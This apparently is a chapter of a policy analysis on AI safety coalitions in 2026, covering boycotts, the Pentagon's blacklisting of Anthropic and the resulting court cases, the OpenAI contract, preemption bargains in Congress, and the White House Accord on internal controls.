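The boycott could have more influence as an example to other companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, puts the value of the Pentagon contract at up to $200 million. Anthropic lost that contract but gained users, who made up some of the cost of its refusal. Other companies may be slightly more willing to refuse such terms if they expect to gain users too. Yet a comment on the Bregman post objected that Anthropic had agreed in December to let government officials use its models for missile and cyber defence.

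QuitGPT's complaints mostly concerned donations and government contracts. OpenAI could have tested its models more thoroughly or released them more slowly without addressing any of those complaints. A developer that loses customers might even become less careful while trying to catch up with rivals, or look for more military work to replace the lost revenue. Nobody has shown that this happened to OpenAI, but it is a real possibility for campaigners to weigh before they target another company.

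### What makes the arrangement last

Cooperation and pressure can continue together for longer if the groups have separate names and funds. Some evidence supports the need to look separate. Simpson and colleagues described two clearly different groups to their participants. They expect the benefit to shrink or even reverse if opponents persuade the public that the groups are one, but they did not test this. Separate names can still be too similar, as PauseAI and Stop AI found after the attack on Altman's home.

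The case for separate funds is supported only by argument. Leicht's point is reasonable, because opponents can easily trace a protest and a policy paper to the same donor. But AI safety has few large donors, so a rule against sharing them would leave some groups with no money. Leicht suggests that groups with a narrower focus or a clear party allegiance could raise money elsewhere.

It is less clear whether moderates should avoid disowning radicals in public. If moderates tell lawmakers to ignore the radicals, they weaken the threat that may be helping them in negotiations, and the radicals may attack them in return. Stop AI has done so with little provocation. Transformer reported that in 2025 one of its protesters jumped on stage at a conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. But Simpson and colleagues think that moderates who openly distance themselves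 might benefit more from the contrast, and Leicht wants safety groups to disagree publicly. The evidence slightly favours open disagreement. A moderate group can say that it would not block a road itself, but it need not ask lawmakers to ignore everyone who does. Violence is different, and PauseAI was right to condemn it without qualification.

Pressure on a company also needs to come with a demand that the company can meet. This claim rests more on the logic of conditional treatment than on any study of AI campaigns. PauseAI's campaign over DeepMind's testing commitments made such a demand, since a company can keep a promise it has already made. QuitGPT's organisers, by contrast, wrote that they could "push OpenAI over the edge", and a company that expects ruin whatever it does has no reason to concede anything.

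The divestment campaign is a partial exception. It aimed to strip a whole industry of its legitimacy, which was nearly impossible, but it seems to have changed what people discussed. A group that mainly wants to influence the public can therefore ask for something no developer will grant, as long as another group is offering the developer terms it could accept.

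## How outsiders divide a coalition

An outsider can also combine offers and pressure to break up a coalition. A company might fund one safety group and sue another, or a government might give one developer a contract and blacklist its rival. Political scientists call this a wedge strategy, which means treating a coalition's members differently to split it or stop it from forming. Most of the research concerns alliances between states. In the clearest AI case, in 2026, the US Defense Department punished Anthropic for refusing its terms and reached an agreement with another developer the same night.

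### Rewards and threats between states

Crawford (2011), in *Preventing Enemy Coalitions*, argued that the wedge strategies most likely to have large effects use selective accommodation. The divider offers one current or potential member concessions or other rewards to leave the others or stay neutral. The divider can instead confront its opponents, putting them under heavy pressure in the hope that they separate. This can backfire, because members under attack have more reason to protect one another.

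One of Crawford's cases is Germany's approach to the Soviet Union in 1939, when Britain and France were seeking a Soviet alliance. Hitler thought Germany needed Soviet neutrality to win a war over Poland if Britain and France joined in. He also expected the shock of a German-Soviet deal to make them abandon Poland. According to *Germany Divides the USSR from Britain and France, 1939*, the policy worked because Germany could offer Moscow strategic benefits that the Allies could not. Germany also asked for little, since the Soviet Union was still uncommitted and only had to make its neutrality formal. Germany's one formal ally, Italy, was weak and favoured a deal. The Soviet Union stayed out of the alliance, but Britain and France went to war over Poland anyway.

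At a 2022 seminar held by CNA (2022), an American defence research organisation, Crawford turned these conditions into questions for a would-be divider. How much would it matter if the target changed sides? Can the divider offer the target more of what it most wants than its adversary can, and deliver it soon and without help? How far does the target have to move? Will the divider's own allies accept the plan?

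CNA studied six recent Russian and Chinese attempts to separate countries from the United States. Only Russia's use of arms sales to divide Turkey from its NATO allies clearly succeeded. Rewards generally worked better than threats, and Chinese pressure on Australia pushed it closer to the United States.

Izumikawa disputes the general claim that rewards work better, citing American policy towards the alliance between China and the Soviet Union early in the Cold War. He argues that dividers usually prefer rewards and turn to coercion when the threat is grave and they have too little to offer. If he is right, coercion's poor record is partly misleading, because dividers use it in the harder cases. CNA's finding that Russia and China often turned to threats after rewards had failed fits this explanation, but six cases are too few to settle the matter.

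### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic already had a Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. According to its later court petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises, the Pentagon insisted in September 2025 that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human.

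Amodei (2026) gave the company's reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to use Claude lawfully would therefore not have met his objection to surveillance. His only objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable to run them, and he wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on their reliability, but the department had not accepted.

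The department threatened to remove Claude from its systems and to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never publicly applied to an American company. It also threatened to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards by invoking the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry. Amodei pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was essential. On February 26 he refused to remove the safeguards, but accepted that the department could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

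President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the next day that they were cutting Anthropic off. Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3. The department's chief information officer then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

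### The Pentagon's reasons

The department can make its argument without wanting to do either of the things Anthropic refused. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief for the government, argued that officials accountable to the public must make decisions about war. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

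This concern had practical grounds. Claude had declined tasks that government users gave it, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract barred its use in an overseas operation. A commander cannot easily plan around software that may refuse an order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, complained in November that Anthropic's limits went much further. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Anthropic says it had kept only two restrictions, so the two sides disagree even about what the company refused.

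Lawfare, a publication on national security law, accepted early on that Claude raised real questions of reliability but thought the designation had serious legal problems. Concern about reliability is a good reason to buy another model but a weaker reason to call the supplier a security threat, especially as the military reportedly kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The department may have kept using it only because no replacement was ready.

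### OpenAI's agreement

Late on Friday, February 27, the day of Trump's announcement, Sam Altman said OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified network. *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* (Tom's Hardware) reported that the deal contained the two conditions over which Anthropic had effectively lost its place.

The contract language OpenAI published is less clear. It allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Its original limits on surveillance also referred to existing law. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) therefore relies heavily on other protections. The models run only in the cloud, which OpenAI says rules out fully autonomous weapons because those would need a model on the device. The company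 also keeps control of its safety systems, and its staff with security clearance monitor the work.

On March 2 the parties added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased personal data. Amodei had used this example, so OpenAI obtained something close to one of Anthropic's demands within three days of the first deal. The new clause still begins by referring to applicable law, and lawyers could argue about what counts as deliberate.

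The department confronted Anthropic while accommodating OpenAI, and its agreement with OpenAI meets most of Crawford's conditions. OpenAI mattered a great deal because its models could replace Claude. The department could offer it a contract at once, without anyone else's help. The department needed OpenAI only to sell, not to turn against Anthropic. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and it asked for the same terms for every developer.

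It is less clear whether officials meant to divide the industry, since a buyer that falls out with one supplier naturally looks for another. But according to Freedom Bunker, a federal judge later found that the department had wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic, which suggests that it also had other companies in mind.

The episode also strained relations between the developers. Amodei wrote an internal post within hours of the OpenAI announcement. It leaked to the press on March 4, and he apologised for its tone in *A statement from Dario Amodei*. After the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies in the spring, Anthropic had much less bargaining power than in February.

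### The "We Will Not Be Divided" letter

On the day of Trump's announcement, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, supporting Anthropic's two limits. The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signatories asked their companies' leaders to "put aside their differences" and keep refusing the Pentagon's demands. They thought the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand", they wrote, as quoted by the blogger Reece (2026).

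Holding a coalition together is a problem of information in some circumstances but not in others. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each accept or refuse the Pentagon's terms. If both refuse, the Pentagon gives way and each gets a contract with the limits it wants, for a payoff of 4. If both accept, they share the work without those limits and each gets 1. A company that refuses alone is blacklisted and gets −2. The result depends on how much a company gains by accepting when the other refuses.

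| What A does | A's payoff if B refuses | A's payoff if B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 4 | −2 |
| Accepts, if being the only supplier is worth 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Accepts, if being the only supplier is worth 6 | 6 | 1 |

If being the only supplier is worth 3, A prefers to refuse as long as B does too. But refusing is risky, so A will refuse only if it thinks B is at least 75% likely to do the same. If each company thought the other was 60% likely to refuse, both would accept, although both would rather refuse together. The signatories are right in this case, because if each company could see that the other meant to refuse, neither would need a contract or a penalty to make it refuse.

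If being the only supplier is worth 6, A does better by accepting, whether or not B does. Knowing that B will refuse wouldn't change A's choice, because A could then have the whole market. To refuse together, the companies would need binding promises with a penalty of more than 2 for breaking them. Each could make its promise conditional on the other's, so that neither had to commit first.

Blacklisting Anthropic probably made the first problem worse. If a company would lose 10 instead of 2 by refusing alone, it has to be about 92% sure the other will refuse before refusing itself. The real payoffs are unknown, but a contract of around $200 million was small for these companies, while Anthropic's executives said the blacklisting could cost it billions. Fear of the penalty therefore probably mattered more than the contract.

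A staff letter could not provide that much certainty, because the signatories did not decide what their companies would sell. But it could make accepting a deal less attractive. If an unpopular deal drove away staff worth 3 to the company, being the only supplier would be worth 3 instead of 6, and knowing the other company's position would again be enough.

OpenAI announced its deal within hours. The number of signatures later rose to almost a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, but the Pentagon went ahead with the designation. The letter and the QuitGPT boycott, in which customers were leaving ChatGPT, may both have helped bring about the March 2 amendment, but nobody can tell how much each contributed.

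The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that Altman had told employees he was seeking a contract with the same safety limits as Anthropic's. The companies could state the same limits and still sign very different contracts. Altman could say that OpenAI had kept both limits, while someone who shared Amodei's worry about gaps in the law could say that the first version of OpenAI's contract gave up one of them.

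A useful pact would have had to specify the clauses, such as one requiring a person to approve every target even where the law does not. Like a joint pause, a joint refusal to sell would also carry antitrust risks.

### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in California. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the actions at issue, including a directive to all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and a ban on defence contractors doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military". Lin called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

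She had blocked the measures provisionally in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and broken the law on how agencies make decisions. The statute in her case, Section 3252, covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She held that it does not cover a company enforcing its contract in good faith. But she left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means, as MeriTalk reported.

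The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that its motive did not matter. He also rejected the free speech claim because, in his view, the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its advocacy on AI policy.

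Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports her view that Congress had in mind threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She wrote that, under the ruling, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a security threat.

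Her worry extends to other developers besides Anthropic, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI also kept control of its safety systems under its Pentagon contract. If refusal training counts as manipulation, OpenAI seems to avoid that label mainly because the Pentagon is content with the contract's terms.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13, preferably by the full appeals court. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. On November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The case was still open in late November. Meanwhile the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but Lin's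 judgment blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

### Declining to buy and punishing speech

Neither court said the Pentagon had to buy a model on terms it disliked, and Amodei had conceded before the lawsuits began that it didn't have to. The First Amendment becomes relevant when the government uses its power to punish a company for what it says. Declining to buy and punishing speech are difficult to tell apart here because Anthropic both refused to sell Claude for surveillance and told the public why AI surveillance was dangerous.

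One test is whether the department would have excluded a company that kept the same restrictions but said nothing in public, or a loud critic that accepted the terms. OpenAI partly fits the second case. It publicly opposed the designation and claimed to share Anthropic's limits, but it accepted the department's wording and got a contract. That supports Katsas's view that the contract terms were decisive, though OpenAI was a much politer critic.

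The penalty, however, did much more than its stated purpose required, which suggests another motive. The department could have protected its own systems without stopping a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military. Lin's case is strongest on this point. The two rulings are consistent about most of what the government did, because they concern different measures under different laws, but they are much harder to reconcile on why it acted.

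Rewards are legally safer than punishment for anyone trying to split a coalition. A government can give a contract to whichever developer accepts its terms, and the others will usually have no legal claim. If it tries to ruin a company that refuses, it may spend months in court, as the Pentagon has.

### Guarding against a wedge

An agreement among companies to limit sales to the Pentagon works only if every capable supplier keeps to it, because the Pentagon needs only one willing seller. If ten companies could do the work and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all ten refused would be only about 35%. At the CNA seminar, Crawford saw a similar weakness in NATO, where decisions need unanimity and an outsider gains a lot by winning over one weak member.

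CNA advises the United States to deepen its alliances early, so that an ally would lose more by leaving later, and to reduce allies' exposure to threats. Before the next negotiation, developers could publish the exact clauses they will insist on. Safety groups could arrange legal help for a company that refuses, or persuade other customers to buy from it. A law against mass surveillance with purchased data would do more than either of these measures, because no developer could then win a contract by offering such surveillance.

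Opponents can also divide campaign groups from one another. If they proposed a federal law that set modest safety rules but overrode state laws, some groups would probably accept it and others would call it a betrayal. Groups that had agreed beforehand on the least they would accept could still disagree about the proposal, but they would have less reason to fear that another group was about to settle.

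The coalition can use the same method on its opponents. The network behind Leading the Future includes investors who object to regulation in general and people connected to OpenAI, which endorsed the Illinois safety law in 2026. Lawmakers could offer OpenAI a single reporting format accepted in every state if it stays neutral on a bill. Neutrality is a much smaller request than active support, and Germany succeeded in 1939 partly because its request was modest. Exempting small developers also gives start-ups less reason to join the larger companies' lobbying. Revenue thresholds in California and New York already exempt small developers from the heaviest duties.

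Campaigners would depend on lawmakers to make such offers and would also have to consult their allies. A group that wants a pause may see a concession to OpenAI as a betrayal and leave, so the coalition would lose a member while trying to split the opposition. If the offer required dropping an important safeguard, such as outside audits, the coalition would also be giving up part of its goal in exchange for OpenAI's neutrality.

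## Friendly and hostile regulators

Campaigners who want lawmakers to offer a company something in return for its neutrality need lawmakers who are willing to do so. Campaigners can refuse to deal with a developer they distrust, but they cannot exclude a government, because its rules bind everyone whether or not campaigners take part. A safety group can lose its best official contacts overnight when an election changes the government, and one level of government can cancel what another has done.

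Safety groups lost a partner when President Trump succeeded President Biden in January 2025. Biden's administration had announced the international network of AI safety institutes. According to Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Trump's administration renamed the American institute CAISI and gave it the extra task of guarding US technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. But elections only partly explain why governments turn away from safety rules. Kraus also notes that France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models in 2023 without a change of president, the same year the French developer Mistral raised €105 million.

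### Turning to the states

Political scientists use the term "venue shopping" for taking a cause to the most receptive authority. Facing a hostile federal government, US safety advocates turned to the states, and California, New York and Illinois passed laws regulating frontier AI developers.

The main threat to this strategy is preemption, the power of federal law to override state law on the same matter. Congress can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Courts tend to presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states in fields they have traditionally governed, but a clearly worded statute can overcome that presumption. Hung (2026) examines this doctrine as it applies to AI.

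In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to ban most state AI laws for ten years without putting federal rules in their place. Dozens of Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, as did more than 140 civil society groups, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Senator Marsha Blackburn cosponsored a five-year compromise but then opposed it. She said that until Congress passed its own protections, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

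Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium further soured its relations with David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's AI adviser. Mint reported in September 2025 that Sacks already distrusted the company because it had hired three senior Biden officials and had ties to Open Philanthropy. Amodei had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord" before the 2024 election.

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that companies control the rules that should restrain them. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Amodei were sincere and that the two sides really disagreed about how far AI would advance. Leicht suggested a political reason for Sacks's choice of target. Attacking people worried about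 jobs or children would have started a fight with powerful Republicans, but the party had no "AI safety senators" to offend.

After losing in Congress, the administration tried to override state AI laws by executive order. The December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over these laws and denied some federal broadband money to states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, a response on the forum LessWrong, welcomed the return to making policy through Congress but rejected the plan because it would replace the most important state laws with "essentially nothing".

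The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has repeatedly argued that only Congress can preempt state law. But pressure on states may work even without a court victory. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

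The White House was hostile at first, but its officials began to take national security risks from AI more seriously after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in cyberattacks. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift. In June Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before release, but in September he dismissed the industry's warnings as a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed a safety accord with six companies.

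Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### The preemption bargain

A year earlier, some people had tried to settle the dispute with a trade in which safety groups would accept preemption of some state laws in return for federal safety rules. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, published a draft law in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* in October 2025. It would require developers that spent heavily on AI research to disclose how they tested for and reduced severe risks. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish a specification of the models' intended behavior, including any changes for children.

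In exchange, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health or disclosure. The freeze would then end automatically, while the federal duties would continue. Ordinary state law, including the common law under which victims sue for damages, would apply to AI throughout.

Industry had a reasonable argument for wanting some rule of this kind. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Its president, Matt Schruers, says some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do so. He adds that inconsistent rules are particularly expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The association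 also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht endorsed the bargain but thought safety groups needed more than Ball offered, at least some light testing before release or minimal regulation of the companies themselves. He expected AI to become a much bigger political issue and thought this would hurt safety groups, because voters cared about jobs and children, not frontier risks. He thought unions and child safety groups would give up a frontier safety clause to win votes for a bill, and that an industry super PAC with $100 million could scare congressional offices out of talking to safety groups. He expected both camps to have less influence after the midterms, so he wanted them to settle while they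 still controlled the debate.

Some people on both sides thought they could do better by refusing a deal. Safety advocates noted that regulation was popular and hoped for a friendlier Congress. Ball's disclosure rules also mostly repeated what California already required. By accepting a deal, safety groups could lose the alliance that had beaten the moratorium, because many of its members would lose state laws they cared about and gain nothing from frontier rules. The proposal may have been an attempt to split safety groups from that alliance, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten, quoted in the wiki entry *Dean Ball*. If so, it was a wedge strategy that used rewards. Leicht reported that people on the industry's side asked why they should compromise when they had all the leverage.

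Whether safety groups should have accepted a deal depended on its strength and the chance of a better federal law later, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a group looks four years ahead and values existing state laws at 1 a year. If it refuses a deal, it gets 4 from those laws, or 14 if Congress replaces them after two years with a strong federal law worth 6 a year. If the probability of that is p, refusing is worth 4 + 10p on average. A weak deal worth 1.5 a year gives the group 6 in total, so refusing is better if p is above 20%. A deal worth 3 a year gives it 12, so refusing is better only if p is above 80%. Ball's version was probably close to the weak deal, so safety groups had good reason to turn it down.

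### What the delay changed

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much stronger version of the bargain. Licensed auditors would inspect large frontier developers every six months, and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. For three years, states would lose the power to regulate how companies build AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The audits would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, whereas Ball's federal duties were permanent.

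Prominent safety groups rejected the draft. Leicht complained in *The Flood* that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan that linked preemption to school shootings and did not mention the safety provisions. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make the law do more harm than good. In terms of the example, he valued the deal below the state laws it would replace.

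The terms then improved. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would instead set a federal minimum and let stronger state laws stand. It would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

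Leicht was right that AI would become a major election issue, but largely wrong that this would cause frontier safety to be neglected. Mythos and the break-ins by AI agents changed the politics, although he had written that warning shots would not be enough to do so. More than two dozen House members joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, and industry money did not keep the subject out of Congress.

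His doubts about allies are harder to judge. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) reports that in June the White House explored a different trade, preemption in return for children's online safety rules. If Congress had accepted it, child safety groups would have had a reason to leave the alliance, while frontier safety groups would have gotten nothing.

Safety advocates were right that waiting would bring a better offer, but they still had no federal law. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's changes, and a Democratic bill needs many Republican votes to survive a veto. The stronger bill may therefore be less likely to become law than the weaker one was. Leicht had warned that a year is a long time in AI development, and models advanced greatly while Congress passed nothing. The delay is a reason against refusing only if an earlier deal could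 have passed, which Leicht thought quite uncertain.

Supporters of preemption who held out probably made the worse bet. Leicht's *The Night Before Preemption* correctly warned that their chance was closing. In 2025 they might have won a three-year freeze in exchange for some disclosure rules. By late 2026 the leading House bill would set only a floor, leaving the strictest state laws in force.

### Anthropic's draft bill

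Anthropic proposed a version of the same trade in autumn 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the company confirmed on October 16 that it was circulating the draft federal bill whose contents had just leaked, although it had written in June that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate".

Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, developers would test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a dangerous model, and no other federal agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic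 quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI objected most to the combination of weak federal powers and broad preemption. The draft appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe. To halt a model, the Commerce Department would have to show in detail why no other measure would work. The judge would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, but would not be required to consider the harm of refusing one. Calvin concluded that the law would leave people less protected than they already were.

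Mowshowitz also objected to the timing. He had warned that opponents of regulation would use the last weeks of the Republican Congress to trade some transparency for preemption, and now Anthropic was offering that trade. In June the company had said that Congress should not preempt state law unless the federal rules at least matched the strongest measures in its framework. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's safety law, said the draft did not meet that condition because it was weaker than the framework.

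Anthony Cimino replied for Anthropic that the draft put the June framework into legal language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He wrote that some members of Congress had deep reservations about any AI law that did not constrain regulation. He noted that Congress also overrides state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices, and that the draft kept state laws on child protection and whistleblowers. The draft's threshold for catastrophic harm came from California law.

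Cimino also defended the judge's role, because a government could abuse the power to halt a model. He compared it to the way officials can seek court orders over urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answered that a workplace accident is an ordinary danger, while a mistake with frontier AI might be permanent. He wanted the government to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards.

Everyone in this dispute wanted testing, outside evaluation and incident reporting. They disagreed about which government should have the power to stop a model, and a person's view on that depends partly on which government they trust least. Someone who fears a president's revenge, as Anthropic has reason to, will want a judge to decide, while someone who expects the federal government to ignore a danger will want the states to keep their powers.

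A law outlasts the officials who first apply it, so a coalition should ask how each provision would work under a hostile administration. The judge's role in Anthropic's draft would work fairly well, because a president could not halt a rival's model on a whim. But under the draft only the Commerce Department can ask for a halt, so a dangerous model might stay in use if the department didn't want to act, although Cimino said the government would keep its other national security powers. Congress could reduce both risks by keeping the judge and letting state attorneys general ask for a halt too.

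### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his administration's name for AI, on September 29, 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text commits them to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
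- an independent outside auditor
- an independent board committee that receives reports and makes sure the company fixes problems

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it has no penalties or enforcement mechanism and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

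Officials met the signatories again on December 3 and announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. The list of companies now had SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI.

| What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 |
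| Have minimum standards for internal controls | January 31, 2027 |
| "Aim to" have an independent board committee review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The accord's dates make it easier for campaigners to check whether a company has hired an auditor. Campaigners can then ask the company to publish the auditor's name and instructions, and give it credit only if it does. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary commitments can also shape what people expect of a reasonable company, including one that did not sign. A victim's lawyer might argue that a developer without an outside auditor had fallen below the industry's standard of care. Lawmakers can also remind the signatories of the accord's statement that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

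### Working with a recent opponent

The administration set up a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy and consult companies, religious organisations and public interest groups. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* names the force's leaders, who include Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who attacked Anthropic's limits on military use, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. In July the commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override some state AI laws. Safety groups would therefore be advising some of the officials they had been opposing.

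Groups that participate in the Force could still learn about the administration's plans and perhaps influence them. The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report should appear around the start of February 2027. The White House may present the groups' participation as approval of self-regulation and use it to argue against a statute. State lawmakers who defended their laws against Washington might also feel abandoned. Groups can limit both risks by giving the Force evidence on particular dangers without endorsing the accord, and by continuing to oppose preemption in public.

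Cooperation between safety groups, large developers and the government also draws accusations of regulatory capture. Sacks repeated the accusation in September, when Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a slowdown. "Go ahead", he wrote in a post reproduced in full in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), arguing that the two companies led the industry and did not need anyone's permission to slow down. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that when Amodei proposed detailed legislation in November, Sacks said that large developers could absorb its fixed costs but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models businesses use.

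Fixed costs can protect large companies from competition. A $5 million audit costs a company with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, but it costs a company with $10 million half. Anthropic's June framework largely avoids this problem. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it covers only developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. If lawmakers extended the rules to those models, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

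Critics have a stronger case about the evaluators. Sacks called the nonprofit evaluator METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion column, adds that the experts who advise a new agency would probably come from groups with the same donors. Bullock, from the safety side, makes the related complaint that Anthropic's draft did not require the government to license evaluators, so they might compete for customers by offering the cheapest and least demanding reviews. Licensing evaluators and paying them from a common fund would answer much of the criticism from both sides.

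The accord is more open to the charge than most bills Sacks's allies oppose. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and it doesn't stop them from choosing their own auditors. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers had already complained in August about rules the White House was discussing privately with the largest companies. Before safety groups help write the accord's standards, they could ask for public drafts and a place for smaller developers in the meetings.

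## Unequal access to AI models for deployers

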